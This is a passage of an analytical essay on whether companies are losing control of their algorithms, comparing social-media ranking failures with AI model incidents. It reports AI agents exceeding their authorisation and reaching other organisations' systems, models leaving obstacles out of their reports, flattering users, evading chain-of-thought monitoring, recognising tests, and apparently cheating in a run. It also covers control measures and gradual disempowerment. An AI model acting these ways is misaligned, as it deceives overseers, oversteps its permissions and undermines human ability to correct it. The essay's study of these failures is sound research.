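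Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", in an interview quoted in Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). Training that punishes every unauthorised step will also produce a model that stops at the first obstacle. Facebook faced a similar trade-off over downstream MSI, and its chief executive would not accept much loss of engagement to fix the problem, whereas OpenAI halted a model's release.

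OpenAI had commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra, since it was competing for business customers with its main rival, Anthropic. It also had reasons besides safety to hold the model back. In 2026 both companies disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authorisation during testing and reached other organisations' systems, and in the best-known case OpenAI did not find out until a week later. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A failed launch would have been unusually damaging then.

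The decision shows that OpenAI could detect a fault and stop before the public encountered it, but not that the company could explain the fault. Jain said that OpenAI would investigate the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Such training can correct a fault even if the developers don't know its cause.

Other companies also catch faults before launch, as Google did with its Nest camera, but the public often doesn't hear about it. OpenAI's cancellation became news because the model had a name and a planned launch month.

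### What OpenAI released instead

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It had tightened its procedures in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During training it has no live connection to the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems, to find weak points before another model does. It built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the new models when employees use them and can halt their tasks.

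OpenAI also became more willing to interrupt its own work. After the summer's incidents, it paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. OpenAI reported that a large run restarted on 28 August, after it had set stricter requirements. A spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2026) said the release of GPT-6 Astra had slipped by several weeks as a result. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models again and had only recently resumed it when GPT-6.2 came out, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

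Both versions of GPT-6.2 were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to leave out obstacles they had met when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". Dishonest reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 may still report much more honestly than the unreleased model, but OpenAI evidently judged the remaining fault acceptable. It was still investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

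GPT-6.2 was also easier to talk out of its rules than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI made it refuse more requests. Because the models are good at finding security flaws, OpenAI tightened their limits on that subject too, and admitted that this made them less useful for legitimate security work. This remedy is far narrower than Google's block on the word "gorilla", but it also reduces harm by giving up some of what the system could do.

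### How much faster the repairs were

The developers ended their failures sooner than Facebook did.

| Episode | How long users were exposed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 feed change | More than two years before the first major repair | New formula for civic and health posts |
| Facebook's ranking bug, 2021–22 | More than four months, on and off | Engineers found and fixed the bug |
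| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | About five days | Rollback |
| Grok's extremist posts, 2025 | 16 hours | Code removed and public account frozen |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Not at all | Release cancelled |

Part of the explanation is technical. A developer keeps earlier versions of a model and can send users' questions to an older one relatively easily. But rolling back a feed's ranking doesn't undo its accumulated effects, such as the accounts people started following while X's ranking was on, or the habits of publishers who learned to write for it.

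But the failures in the table also differ in how visible they were. Anyone who read Grok's posts about Hitler could see that something was wrong. Instagram's feed is a recommender system, and when it filled with videos of killings in February 2025, Meta also ended the surge within a day or two. How quickly a company fixes a fault seems to depend at least as much on how visible the fault is as on which company is responsible. If OpenAI was accurate in describing GPT-4o after its April update as "noticeably more" sycophantic, the model was already flattering users before the update. OpenAI made no emergency rollback then, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

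A better test of developers' ability to correct their models would count how many known faults they can reduce. Anthropic published such a study in August 2026, in which automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research, mitigated all ten target failures. Anthropic measured this result itself. If it holds up elsewhere, developers can produce repairs much more cheaply than Facebook's feed engineers could. Mitigating a failure may still leave some of it in place, however, and someone had to identify the ten targets first. In April 2025 OpenAI had no test that could detect flattery, and being able to make repairs quickly would not have helped until it had one.

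### When a model recognises a test

Most of the evidence that developers steer well comes from their own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. But Astra was also harder to monitor through its chain of thought. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* calls this the model's central tension, since its behaviour could improve on tests while people became less able to see how it reached its decisions.

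The trend in monitoring continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model behaves as intended. But it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

This second change could make the scores misleading. Suppose a model oversteps its authority in 5 of every 1,000 real tasks, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the tests will show only 1 case in 1,000. If the next model oversteps in 10 of every 1,000 real tasks and recognises 90% of tests, the tests will again show 1 in 1,000, even though the real rate has doubled.

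Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently during it, and OpenAI's scores may be accurate. But thezvi argues that if models get better at recognising tests while their scores stay flat, the developer's position is probably getting worse. He expects reading the chain of thought to become nearly useless in the cases that matter most. For now, he concedes, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

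Recommender platforms also had a gap between trial and launch, because publishers and video makers had little reason to adapt to a small trial. A platform can reduce this gap by running a larger trial for longer. Larger or longer tests won't solve the problem for a language-model developer if the model still recognises each one as a test.

OpenAI says that it does not rely on any single safeguard, and since the summer of 2026 it has monitored every internal use of its models that involves tools. This addresses part of the problem, because monitoring real work doesn't require the model to mistake a test for a real task. But someone still has to notice what the monitor reports, and Knight's staff did not act on the 97 e-mails its router sent them before the trading failure.

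These measurements also track the same ability over time, which the evidence on Facebook does not. OpenAI reports that its ability to explain behaviour from a model's written reasoning fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests fell again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Over the same months, the company became better able to stop a model, and its models' obedience scores rose and then held steady.

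### Good answers and bad effects

Developers test a language model's answers one conversation at a time. Such tests would have missed the recommender platforms' worst failures. Most posts that Facebook's formula promoted were acceptable individually, and the harm came from showing millions of people more of the quarrelsome ones.

Chatbots can have similar effects. Suppose 10,000 students each ask a chatbot to suggest a topic for an essay on the French Revolution, and it suggests the price of bread to 6,000 of them. The topic is good, and anyone grading a single answer would approve it. But teachers across the country would receive 6,000 essays about bread, and topics that used to attract a few curious students would attract none. The Model Spec and a set of test questions might not reveal this.

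The flattering update was partly a failure of this sort. Each compliment was harmless, and many users liked it, so the thumbs-up data encouraged more. But repeated agreement over weeks could harm someone, especially someone lonely or unwell. OpenAI's first statement admitted that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and that one default personality could not suit 500 million people. Its longer account said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. OpenAI had missed this change in use, which no test of the model alone would have shown.

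OpenAI may have learned to consider such effects before a launch. In March 2026 it indefinitely shelved a planned sexually explicit mode for ChatGPT. According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, OpenAI lacked hard data on how intimate conversations with AI affect users and society, and wanted long-term research on the question. Facebook launched its 2018 feed change without comparable data on how it would affect publishers. But OpenAI was also dropping other side projects at the time, so it may have had commercial reasons too. And by its own account, hard evidence about the wider effects of intimate chatbots did not yet exist, although hundreds of millions of people were already confiding in ordinary ones.

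Developers could collect this evidence more cleanly than Twitter did with its control group, because chatbot conversations are mostly private and one user's version affects other users less than a ranked feed does. A company could keep a random 1% of willing users on an older or less agreeable version for a year, then ask both groups how they are sleeping, how often they see friends and whether they regret any big decisions. OpenAI's account of its launch process describes small trials of new versions but no long-running comparison group.

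Like Facebook's tests, a control group would miss effects that reach everybody. If the same chatbot wrote half the country's letters to newspapers, readers in the control group would see them too.

Outsiders could do part of the work without permission. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to use one version of X's feed for seven weeks and then measured their opinions. Researchers could assign volunteers to different chatbots in the same way. The Times asked Grok 41 questions and established how far its answers leaned, a result comparable to Twitter's finding about the reach of political parties. That test can't show whether reading Grok's answers changed anyone's mind.

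### A language model inside the feed

X now uses both kinds of system together, since the model that ranks its "For You" feed is based on Grok.

Facebook's 2018 formula counted insults and compliments the same way. This was one of its worst faults, and a language model could in principle fix it by reading the comments. A platform could describe in a paragraph what it means by a good conversation, have the model score millions of comments against that description, and have people check a sample, as developers do with their own models' answers. Users could also write their own instructions, for example to see fewer arguments about parking.

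According to X's published description, its Grok-based ranker learns from each user's past engagement, so the better model still predicts engagement, the same stand-in measure as before. Replacing the predictor doesn't add a written specification or training on people's judgements, which give language-model developers their advantage over platforms. The change may also make the feed harder to explain, because a learned model now replaces most of the old hand-written rules.

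Connecting a chatbot to a ranked feed also lets a fault pass from one to the other. According to xAI, Grok's extremist answers in July 2025 came partly from users' posts on X. Grok then published its answers on X, where the ranked feed could show them to more people, whose replies became new material for Grok. xAI could remove the old code and freeze one account, but it would have to monitor the chatbot and the feed together to test for this kind of cycle.

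## Passing errors, choices or a loss of capacity: the argument premise by premise

Most companies in these cases got effects that they had not wanted. That alone doesn't show that owners are losing control, because a company that launches ten times as many features can fail more often while getting better at steering. Anyone who thinks that control is slipping needs a longer argument:

1. In these episodes, the owners could not bring about the effects they wanted.
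2. The causes were scale, learned behaviour and users who adapt, and ordinary engineering does not remove them.
3. Scale, learned behaviour and adaptation are growing faster than the means of controlling them.
4. Therefore owners are losing steering capacity.

If the owners could have changed their algorithms' effects but wouldn't pay to do so, the failures were choices. If ordinary engineering can remove the causes, they were errors. And if the owners' control is keeping up with their algorithms, they may be steering badly without getting any worse at it.

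### Twelve cases, five abilities

The table leaves out Citigroup's mistaken sale because a trader's typing error caused it. The last column gives a similar earlier or later failure at the same company.

| Episode | Foresee | Detect | Explain | Correct | Stop | Similar failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's router, 2012 | No | At once | Afterwards | No | After 45 minutes | Test-data loss, 2011 |
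| Facebook's feed change, 2018 | Suspected | Within a year | Yes | Partly, then declined | Not tried | Other faulty weights, to 2021 |
| Facebook's ranking bug, 2021–22 | No | Within a month of the first surge | After months | Yes | No | Instagram's violent videos, 2025 |
| Twitter's political skew, 2021 | No | After up to four years | No | Not tried | Not tried | Gain for the right again, 2023 |
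| Facebook's ad categories, 2017 | No | Outsiders did | Yes | Partly | Yes | 2018, 2019 and 2020 |
| Facebook's automatic pages, 2019 | No | Outsiders did | Yes | Partly | Not tried | Up to 2022 |
| YouTube's children's videos, 2017 | No | Outsiders did | Partly | Not for long | No | AI videos, 2025–26 |
| Google Photos and "gorilla", 2015 | No | Outsiders did | Yes | Not shown | Yes | "Gun" label in another service, 2020 |
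| Zillow Offers, 2021 | No | Yes | Partly | Not shown | Yes | None |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Staff uneasy | Within days | Partly | Partly | Yes | Milder flattery before |
| Grok's extremist posts, 2025 | No | Outsiders did | Partly | Partly | Yes | "White genocide" posts, May 2025 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Not needed | Not yet | Partly | Yes | Omissions in GPT-6.2's reports |

Only OpenAI, with GPT-6.1 Astra, clearly knew about the problem before the public encountered it. This is weaker evidence of poor foresight than it seems, because nearly all of these cases became known by surprising somebody. Problems that companies caught in time would rarely appear among them.

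In six of the twelve cases the company switched off or withheld what had gone wrong, but only the repair of the ranking bug clearly lasted. In the three cases marked "not tried" under "Stop", the cause was part of how the company's main product worked.

The last column is nearly full, partly because "similar" is a loose word. A stricter test is whether the same kind of fault returned in the same product after the company knew about it. Five cases meet this test: the ad categories, the automatic pages, the children's videos, Grok's posts and the inaccurate reporting by OpenAI's models. In all five, outsiders supplied the material or a learned model produced the behaviour. Knight's forgotten code and Facebook's ranking bug were faults in ordinary software, and neither is known to have returned after the company dealt with it. This modestly supports the second premise, but the set of cases is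 small and hand-picked.

### Did the owners fail to get what they wanted?

Some owners plainly did. Knight gained nothing from its runaway trades, Zillow lost money on thousands of homes, and OpenAI's written specification discourages flattery.

Facebook's feed is the main counterexample. By April 2020 the company had a fix that had worked in trials, but Zuckerberg would not extend it if doing so greatly reduced engagement. From then on, Facebook could probably have reduced the effect that the fix targeted, but it chose to protect engagement.

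Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" doesn't cover effects of this kind, though it is a natural source of support for the capacity-loss reading. A *Book Review* of his work points out that he includes refinery accidents but leaves out the greenhouse gases from burning fuel, because those harms are diffuse and happen by design. A feed that makes millions of people slightly angrier is more like those emissions than like a refinery accident.

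A defender of the first premise can reply that a company doesn't really have an option if taking it would be ruinous. A café that could end noise complaints only by closing at noon doesn't really control its noise. This reply has some force for Twitter or Facebook if the only remedy is to turn off ranking, which cuts usage at once. It is weaker for the downstream term in Facebook's formula, because the public documents don't show how much engagement the company would have lost by changing it.

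Competition can also make it harder for a company to restrain its algorithms. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that TikTok put pressure on its rivals to fill their feeds with more recommendations. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that companies that keep strict human oversight will probably lose ground to those that hand more decisions to AI. If so, each company could steer its own system, but the industry as a whole could not avoid giving up oversight. That would be a serious loss of control, and governments would have to repair it, since better engineering at one company wouldn't help. But it isn't inevitable. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while competing hard for business customers.

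Twitter's skew doesn't count for or against the premise. The company had never decided how much its feed should amplify each party, so the skew didn't depart from anything it intended.

### An owner with perfect foresight

Suppose each owner had known before every launch how the change would affect users over the following years, but had received no extra help in designing repairs or choosing goals. Which of the twelve episodes would still have happened?

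Seven of the failures would probably not have happened. Knight would have delayed its launch until someone found the eighth server. Facebook would not have installed the faulty 2019 code and would have kept rare profile terms out of its ad tool. Google would have left out one label, and Zillow would have bought fewer homes. OpenAI and xAI would have held back their updates.

Five of the cases would probably have occurred in some form even with perfect foresight. Facebook might have launched a milder feed in 2018, but it had already seen the effects by the time of its refusal in 2020, so foresight would have added little. It also knew from 2019 that its software was making pages for extremist groups, and the software still made one for the Proud Boys in January 2021. YouTube would have known that rewarding viewing time would attract producers of strange children's videos, but not how to rank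 videos in a way that nobody could exploit. Twitter would have learned of the skew but would still have had to decide whether it was unfair. OpenAI would have made the same decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since its tests had already shown what foresight would have revealed.

The seven that disappear are not necessarily errors. Foreseeing is one of the five abilities, so an owner who needed someone to foresee the problem lacked part of its capacity to steer. It matters how hard the missing foresight was to get. An hour's work by a second technician would have given Knight enough of it, but Zillow could not have found out when the housing market was about to turn, however much it checked.

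We can also reverse the experiment, so that the owners have no seer but would pay almost anything to spare their users harm. Facebook would then stop generating pages in 2019 and extend its repair in April 2020, and YouTube would let parents turn off AI videos. But Knight's router would still run for 45 minutes, the ranking bug would still take months to find, and OpenAI would still launch the flattering model. The choice reading therefore explains why some harms lasted, but not most of the surprises.

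### Could ordinary engineering remove the causes?

Perrow gives the best-known reason for doubt. He blamed such accidents on complexity (unplanned interactions between parts) and tight coupling (too little time to intervene). Where a system has both, a major accident becomes more likely over time regardless of the safety steps people take, according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short summary on an American health agency's website. "Normal" refers to how the system works, so a normal accident can happen as rarely as once in fifty years.

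Knight's router was both complex and tightly coupled. Most of the other systems were complex but loosely coupled. Facebook, for example, had years to change its weights, and Twitter had years to examine its skew. By Perrow's criteria, the failures of these loosely coupled systems were not normal accidents, and a lack of time does not explain them.

The rival school studies high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that learn from small failures. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists constant training and the use of simulation to imagine failures among their other habits. It also raises the possibility that such an organisation is "more chimera than reality". *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, which draws on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, criticises both schools. It credits Perrow with seeing the difficulties but calls him "unnecessarily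 pessimistic" about dealing with them, and proposes a systems approach instead. Perrow was more optimistic about air traffic control, which he thought had become both simpler and less tightly coupled through better organisation and technical fixes.

The cases include many simple fixes. A limit on Knight's total positions would have stopped the router in under a minute. Citigroup added its missing block within eleven days. A minimum audience size would have excluded every hateful profile term that ProPublica used. Where such simple fixes were available, the second premise is false.

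In all these repairs, a program can count shares, bitcoins or the members of an audience before releasing the output, and block it if the count is wrong, without knowing what caused the error. Quarrelling and flattery are harder to count, because someone has to judge each item or look at the combined effect of many items, so the causes in the second premise matter for these harms.

Scale is the most familiar. Engineering usually makes a fault rarer without eliminating it. If a company cuts its rate of harmful answers from one in a million to one in 10 million while its users ask 20 times as many questions, the number of harmful answers doubles. But scale is partly a choice, since Facebook could have generated fewer pages.

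Mistakes that would be obvious in ordinary code are harder to see in learned behaviour. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test score included credit for flagging cases that a doctor had already spotted. This mistake is easy to fix once someone finds it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods for finding such mistakes to improve greatly, but accept that they aren't good enough yet.

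Some learned behaviour is hard to fix even when engineers can see it. Training a model never to exceed its instructions also makes it give up too soon, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Engineers can improve that trade-off but may never remove it.

User adaptation is the hardest cause to remove, because users also adapt to each repair. High-reliability practice offers limited help here. The crew of an aircraft carrier can learn from a near miss without the weather adapting to their new procedures, whereas users look for ways around a repair.

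Language models may narrow the gap between harms a program can count and harms that need judgement. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests using them as automated judges to check a system's actions before it carries them out. A platform could use such a judge to hold back a cartoon of a dentist torturing someone. But the judge would also be a learned model with an error rate, and producers would start testing which cartoons it let through.

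The second premise therefore holds best where recognising harm takes judgement and people gain by getting round the rules, as with YouTube. It fails for Knight, Citigroup and the ad categories. The ranking bug is also strong evidence against it, because the engineers eventually found and removed the fault.

### Is control falling behind?

The third premise compares two rates of growth. Suppose a warehouse doubles its deliveries every year but increases its number of inspectors by only half. Each year the inspectors can check only three quarters of the share they checked the year before, so the share falls from 100% to 42% in three years. A company could lose the capacity to steer its algorithms in the same way, even while spending more on control than ever.

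The broadest argument of this kind comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human labour and cooperation. For more than a century, about 60% of American output has gone to labour. If AI does the work instead, companies and governments will need people less and may answer to them less. The paper compares such a government to a state that lives on oil revenue and can neglect its taxpayers. The systems also affect one another, since companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

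Two steps in this argument apply directly to the owners of algorithms. One is that AI may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise it closely. The other is that society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system meets its specification. This already happened on a smaller scale at Facebook, where the software followed its specification and the feed still filled with quarrels.

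But Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mainly about humanity's influence, while the cases here are about the influence of particular companies. A company with perfect control could still build a feed that leaves its users with very little influence. If companies were losing control, that would support one part of the argument, but firm control would not refute it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. Societies also push back through protest, politics and conflict, and they act on what they believe about a technology as much as on what it does. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*: technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. The cases include some pushback. Researchers and campaigners found Facebook's extremist pages, a regulator changed how YouTube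 could advertise to children, and a jury held YouTube responsible for hooking young users.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the related objection that a slow change gives people time to understand it, so they will be able to respond better later than they could now, perhaps with the help of AI. The platforms' record is discouraging, because Facebook and Twitter mostly didn't use the time they had. Facebook's researchers had found the link between clicks and negative comments within a year, but the first major repair took more than two. Twitter had the data to measure its political skew from 2016 and apparently didn't look until 2020.

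*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Kulveit and colleagues are too optimistic in assuming that institutions start out serving people well enough to correct themselves. If institutions serve people less well than that today, the rest of the argument needs re-examination. The post also summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people hand tasks to AI because it is faster, lose the skills, and then find it harder to resist handing over more. Something like this happened on a small scale at Knight, where by 2012 nobody seems to have remembered what the old flag did.

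Narayanan and Kapoor expect human control to keep up with AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which spread over decades and left people in charge. They describe many forms of control between trusting a system completely and approving each of its actions, including audits, monitoring, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a limit. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be commercially viable. They expect a system that misreads simple commands to be abandoned before anyone trusts it with important ones.

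GPT-6.1 Astra fits this prediction well, since OpenAI kept it in the laboratory when it proved unreliable. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the risks of AI to come mainly from its deployment, not its development. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing reached other organisations' systems.

They also make an exception for social media, which covers most of the cases here. Social media companies arguably underemphasised safety, market pressure didn't align their revenue with the public good, and regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why social media has differed from transport. Investigators can usually say whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about what feeds do to people. Societies have also had more than a century to develop standards for transport. They write that some future uses of AI will be more like transport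 and others more like social media. Someone could therefore share their optimism about control and still be quite pessimistic about recommender systems.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, on the forum LessWrong, calls it "deeply wrong" to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It also disputes that a technology must resemble earlier ones if its effects arrive gradually. Derek Thompson (2026) takes up the same question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but not about risks, because he thinks AI acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect. GPT-4o's flattery supports a mild version of this claim about foresight.

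In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan play down foresight and recommend resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that it can cope with harm whatever the source. They accept that attackers can use a new ability without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it. They oppose most restrictions on what companies may release, since these fall on people who haven't caused harm and are hard to enforce when the methods are widely known. Resilience may be good policy, but by recommending it they partly concede Thompson's point, because society needs these defences when it can't rely on owners to foresee what their systems will do.

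There is little direct evidence of a trend, and it is mixed. Facebook's learned ranker left engineers fewer settings to adjust than the old formula had. OpenAI's latest models are harder to monitor through their written reasoning, but the company has become better at halting them. A developer that can halt a model more reliably can often manage with less ability to explain it, because it can send users back to an older model. A platform that depends on its feed for revenue can't stop it so easily, so losing the ability to explain its ranking would do more harm.

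### Why more failures in the news may not mean less control

It's tempting to use the cases themselves as evidence of a trend, since they seem to come more often after 2015. But the number of failures that people hear about is a product of four things:

failures in the news = changes made × share that go wrong × share that someone notices × share that reaches the press

Failures in the news could triple over ten years even if each change companies made became half as likely to go wrong. This would happen if companies made twice as many changes, people noticed twice as large a share of the faults, and newspapers reported one and a half times as large a share of those (2 × ½ × 2 × 1½ = 3). For most of the cases here, we don't know the total number of changes. For example, nobody outside Facebook knows how many ranking changes it made between 2018 and 2022, so outsiders can't calculate what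 share of them went wrong.

The same arithmetic can hide a decline. If changes go wrong twice as often but people notice half as large a share of the faults, the number of known faults stays the same. That could happen if models recognise tests, or if a company closes a tool, such as CrowdTangle, that outsiders relied on to monitor it.

Larger systems also make each failure look worse. A five-day fault in a product with 500 million users causes the same total exposure as a 500-day fault in a product with 5 million. Harm does grow with scale, and the public has reason to care about it, but the owner of the larger product may repair faults a hundred times faster.

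Companies also have some control over what outsiders learn. After The Verge reported the ranking bug, Carpenter noted that Meta's spokesman gave no data to support the claim that the bug had little effect. He also doubted that disclosure laws would help much, because he expected companies to study themselves less and write less down if they had to hand over more internal documents. Their record would then look better even though they had become less able to detect faults.

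His remedy was to make the companies smaller, through competition or antitrust action. That would work only if size is what makes platforms hard to steer. Size was not the main problem at Knight, which was far smaller than Facebook, and several of Facebook's worst failures came from a formula that a smaller company could have used.

None of this refutes the third premise. It does show that a collection of famous failures, including this one, can't establish it.

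### Measures that could show a trend

A better test would take the same measurements at the same companies every year, one for each ability.

| Ability | Measure | Sign of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee | Share of launches whose effects fell within the range staff predicted | Falls |
| Detect | Share of known faults that staff found before outsiders did | Falls |
| Explain | Typical diagnosis interval, for faults of equal severity | Lengthens |
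| Correct | Share of repaired faults that return within a year | Rises |
| Stop | Time from the order to the halt, in unannounced drills | Lengthens |

Large companies probably hold much of this already. Meta grades its incidents, and OpenAI records what its new models do before and after launch. But the measures are easy to spoil. If managers reward short diagnosis times, staff will be tempted to grade hard faults as less severe or to declare the cause found too early, so an outside auditor would have to check a sample of the grades. Citigroup had tested each system separately, and its history suggests also checking the stopping measure by testing whole chains of systems together.

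Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little help, separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). For example, two hypothetical travel assistants each book 90 trips out of 100 correctly. One fails every time a trip includes a night train, so its owner can warn customers or block those requests. The other fails at random, so its owner cannot plan around the failures.

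*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes a wider set of measures, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These would show how much companies delegate to AI, but not how well they steer it. A shop that lets software set its prices may earn the profits it wanted, yet have fewer people who could notice if it stopped earning them.

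Any of these measures needs a clear definition of human help. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. In a newsletter post, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google did not say what it counted as human intervention or how many attempts the result took. Google also reported that the agents seemed to have cheated in an earlier run, after which it added safeguards and started again. It did not release the prompt, the code or the logs. If restarts count as help one year but not the next, the agents will appear to need people less even if nothing has changed.

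### What incident databases can supply

Public databases of AI failures cover many companies over many years, which makes them a natural place to look for a trend. Narayanan and Kapoor value them but warn in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the AI Incident Database takes its entries from news reports. Its contents therefore depend on what journalists found out and thought worth printing. A rise in entries after 2022 could reflect journalists paying more attention to chatbots as much as any change in the chatbots.

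The databases also lack information needed for the five measures, since they don't record how many systems were running without trouble, how long staff took to find a cause, or whether the repair held. They miss most faults that companies fixed before launch, and they can count a failure and its remedy separately, as they did with Google Photos.

Researchers can estimate how many failures the databases miss by borrowing a method ecologists use to count fish in a pond. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the higher the estimate of the total. Suppose a news-based database lists 60 failures at a group of companies in one year, and a regulator separately collects 40 from the companies' own records. If 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 12, or 200, of which the database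 lists 30%.

The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. They probably aren't, since a scandal is more likely than a minor fault to reach both the newspapers and the regulator, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. But using the same method every year could at least suggest whether a rise in reported failures came from more failures or from better reporting.

The databases can now provide a history of kinds of failure. They can show that Facebook's ad categories came back, or that Grok's scandal in July 2025 followed one in May. This history can help engineers decide what to test for and help anyone check a company's claim that a problem was isolated.

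Measuring a trend would require the second list. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers among the policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be. A reporting rule could require a report for every fault above a fixed severity, with its dates and the number of changes made that year. It could also punish companies more heavily for missing reports than for embarrassing ones, to allow for Carpenter's worry about companies that write less down.
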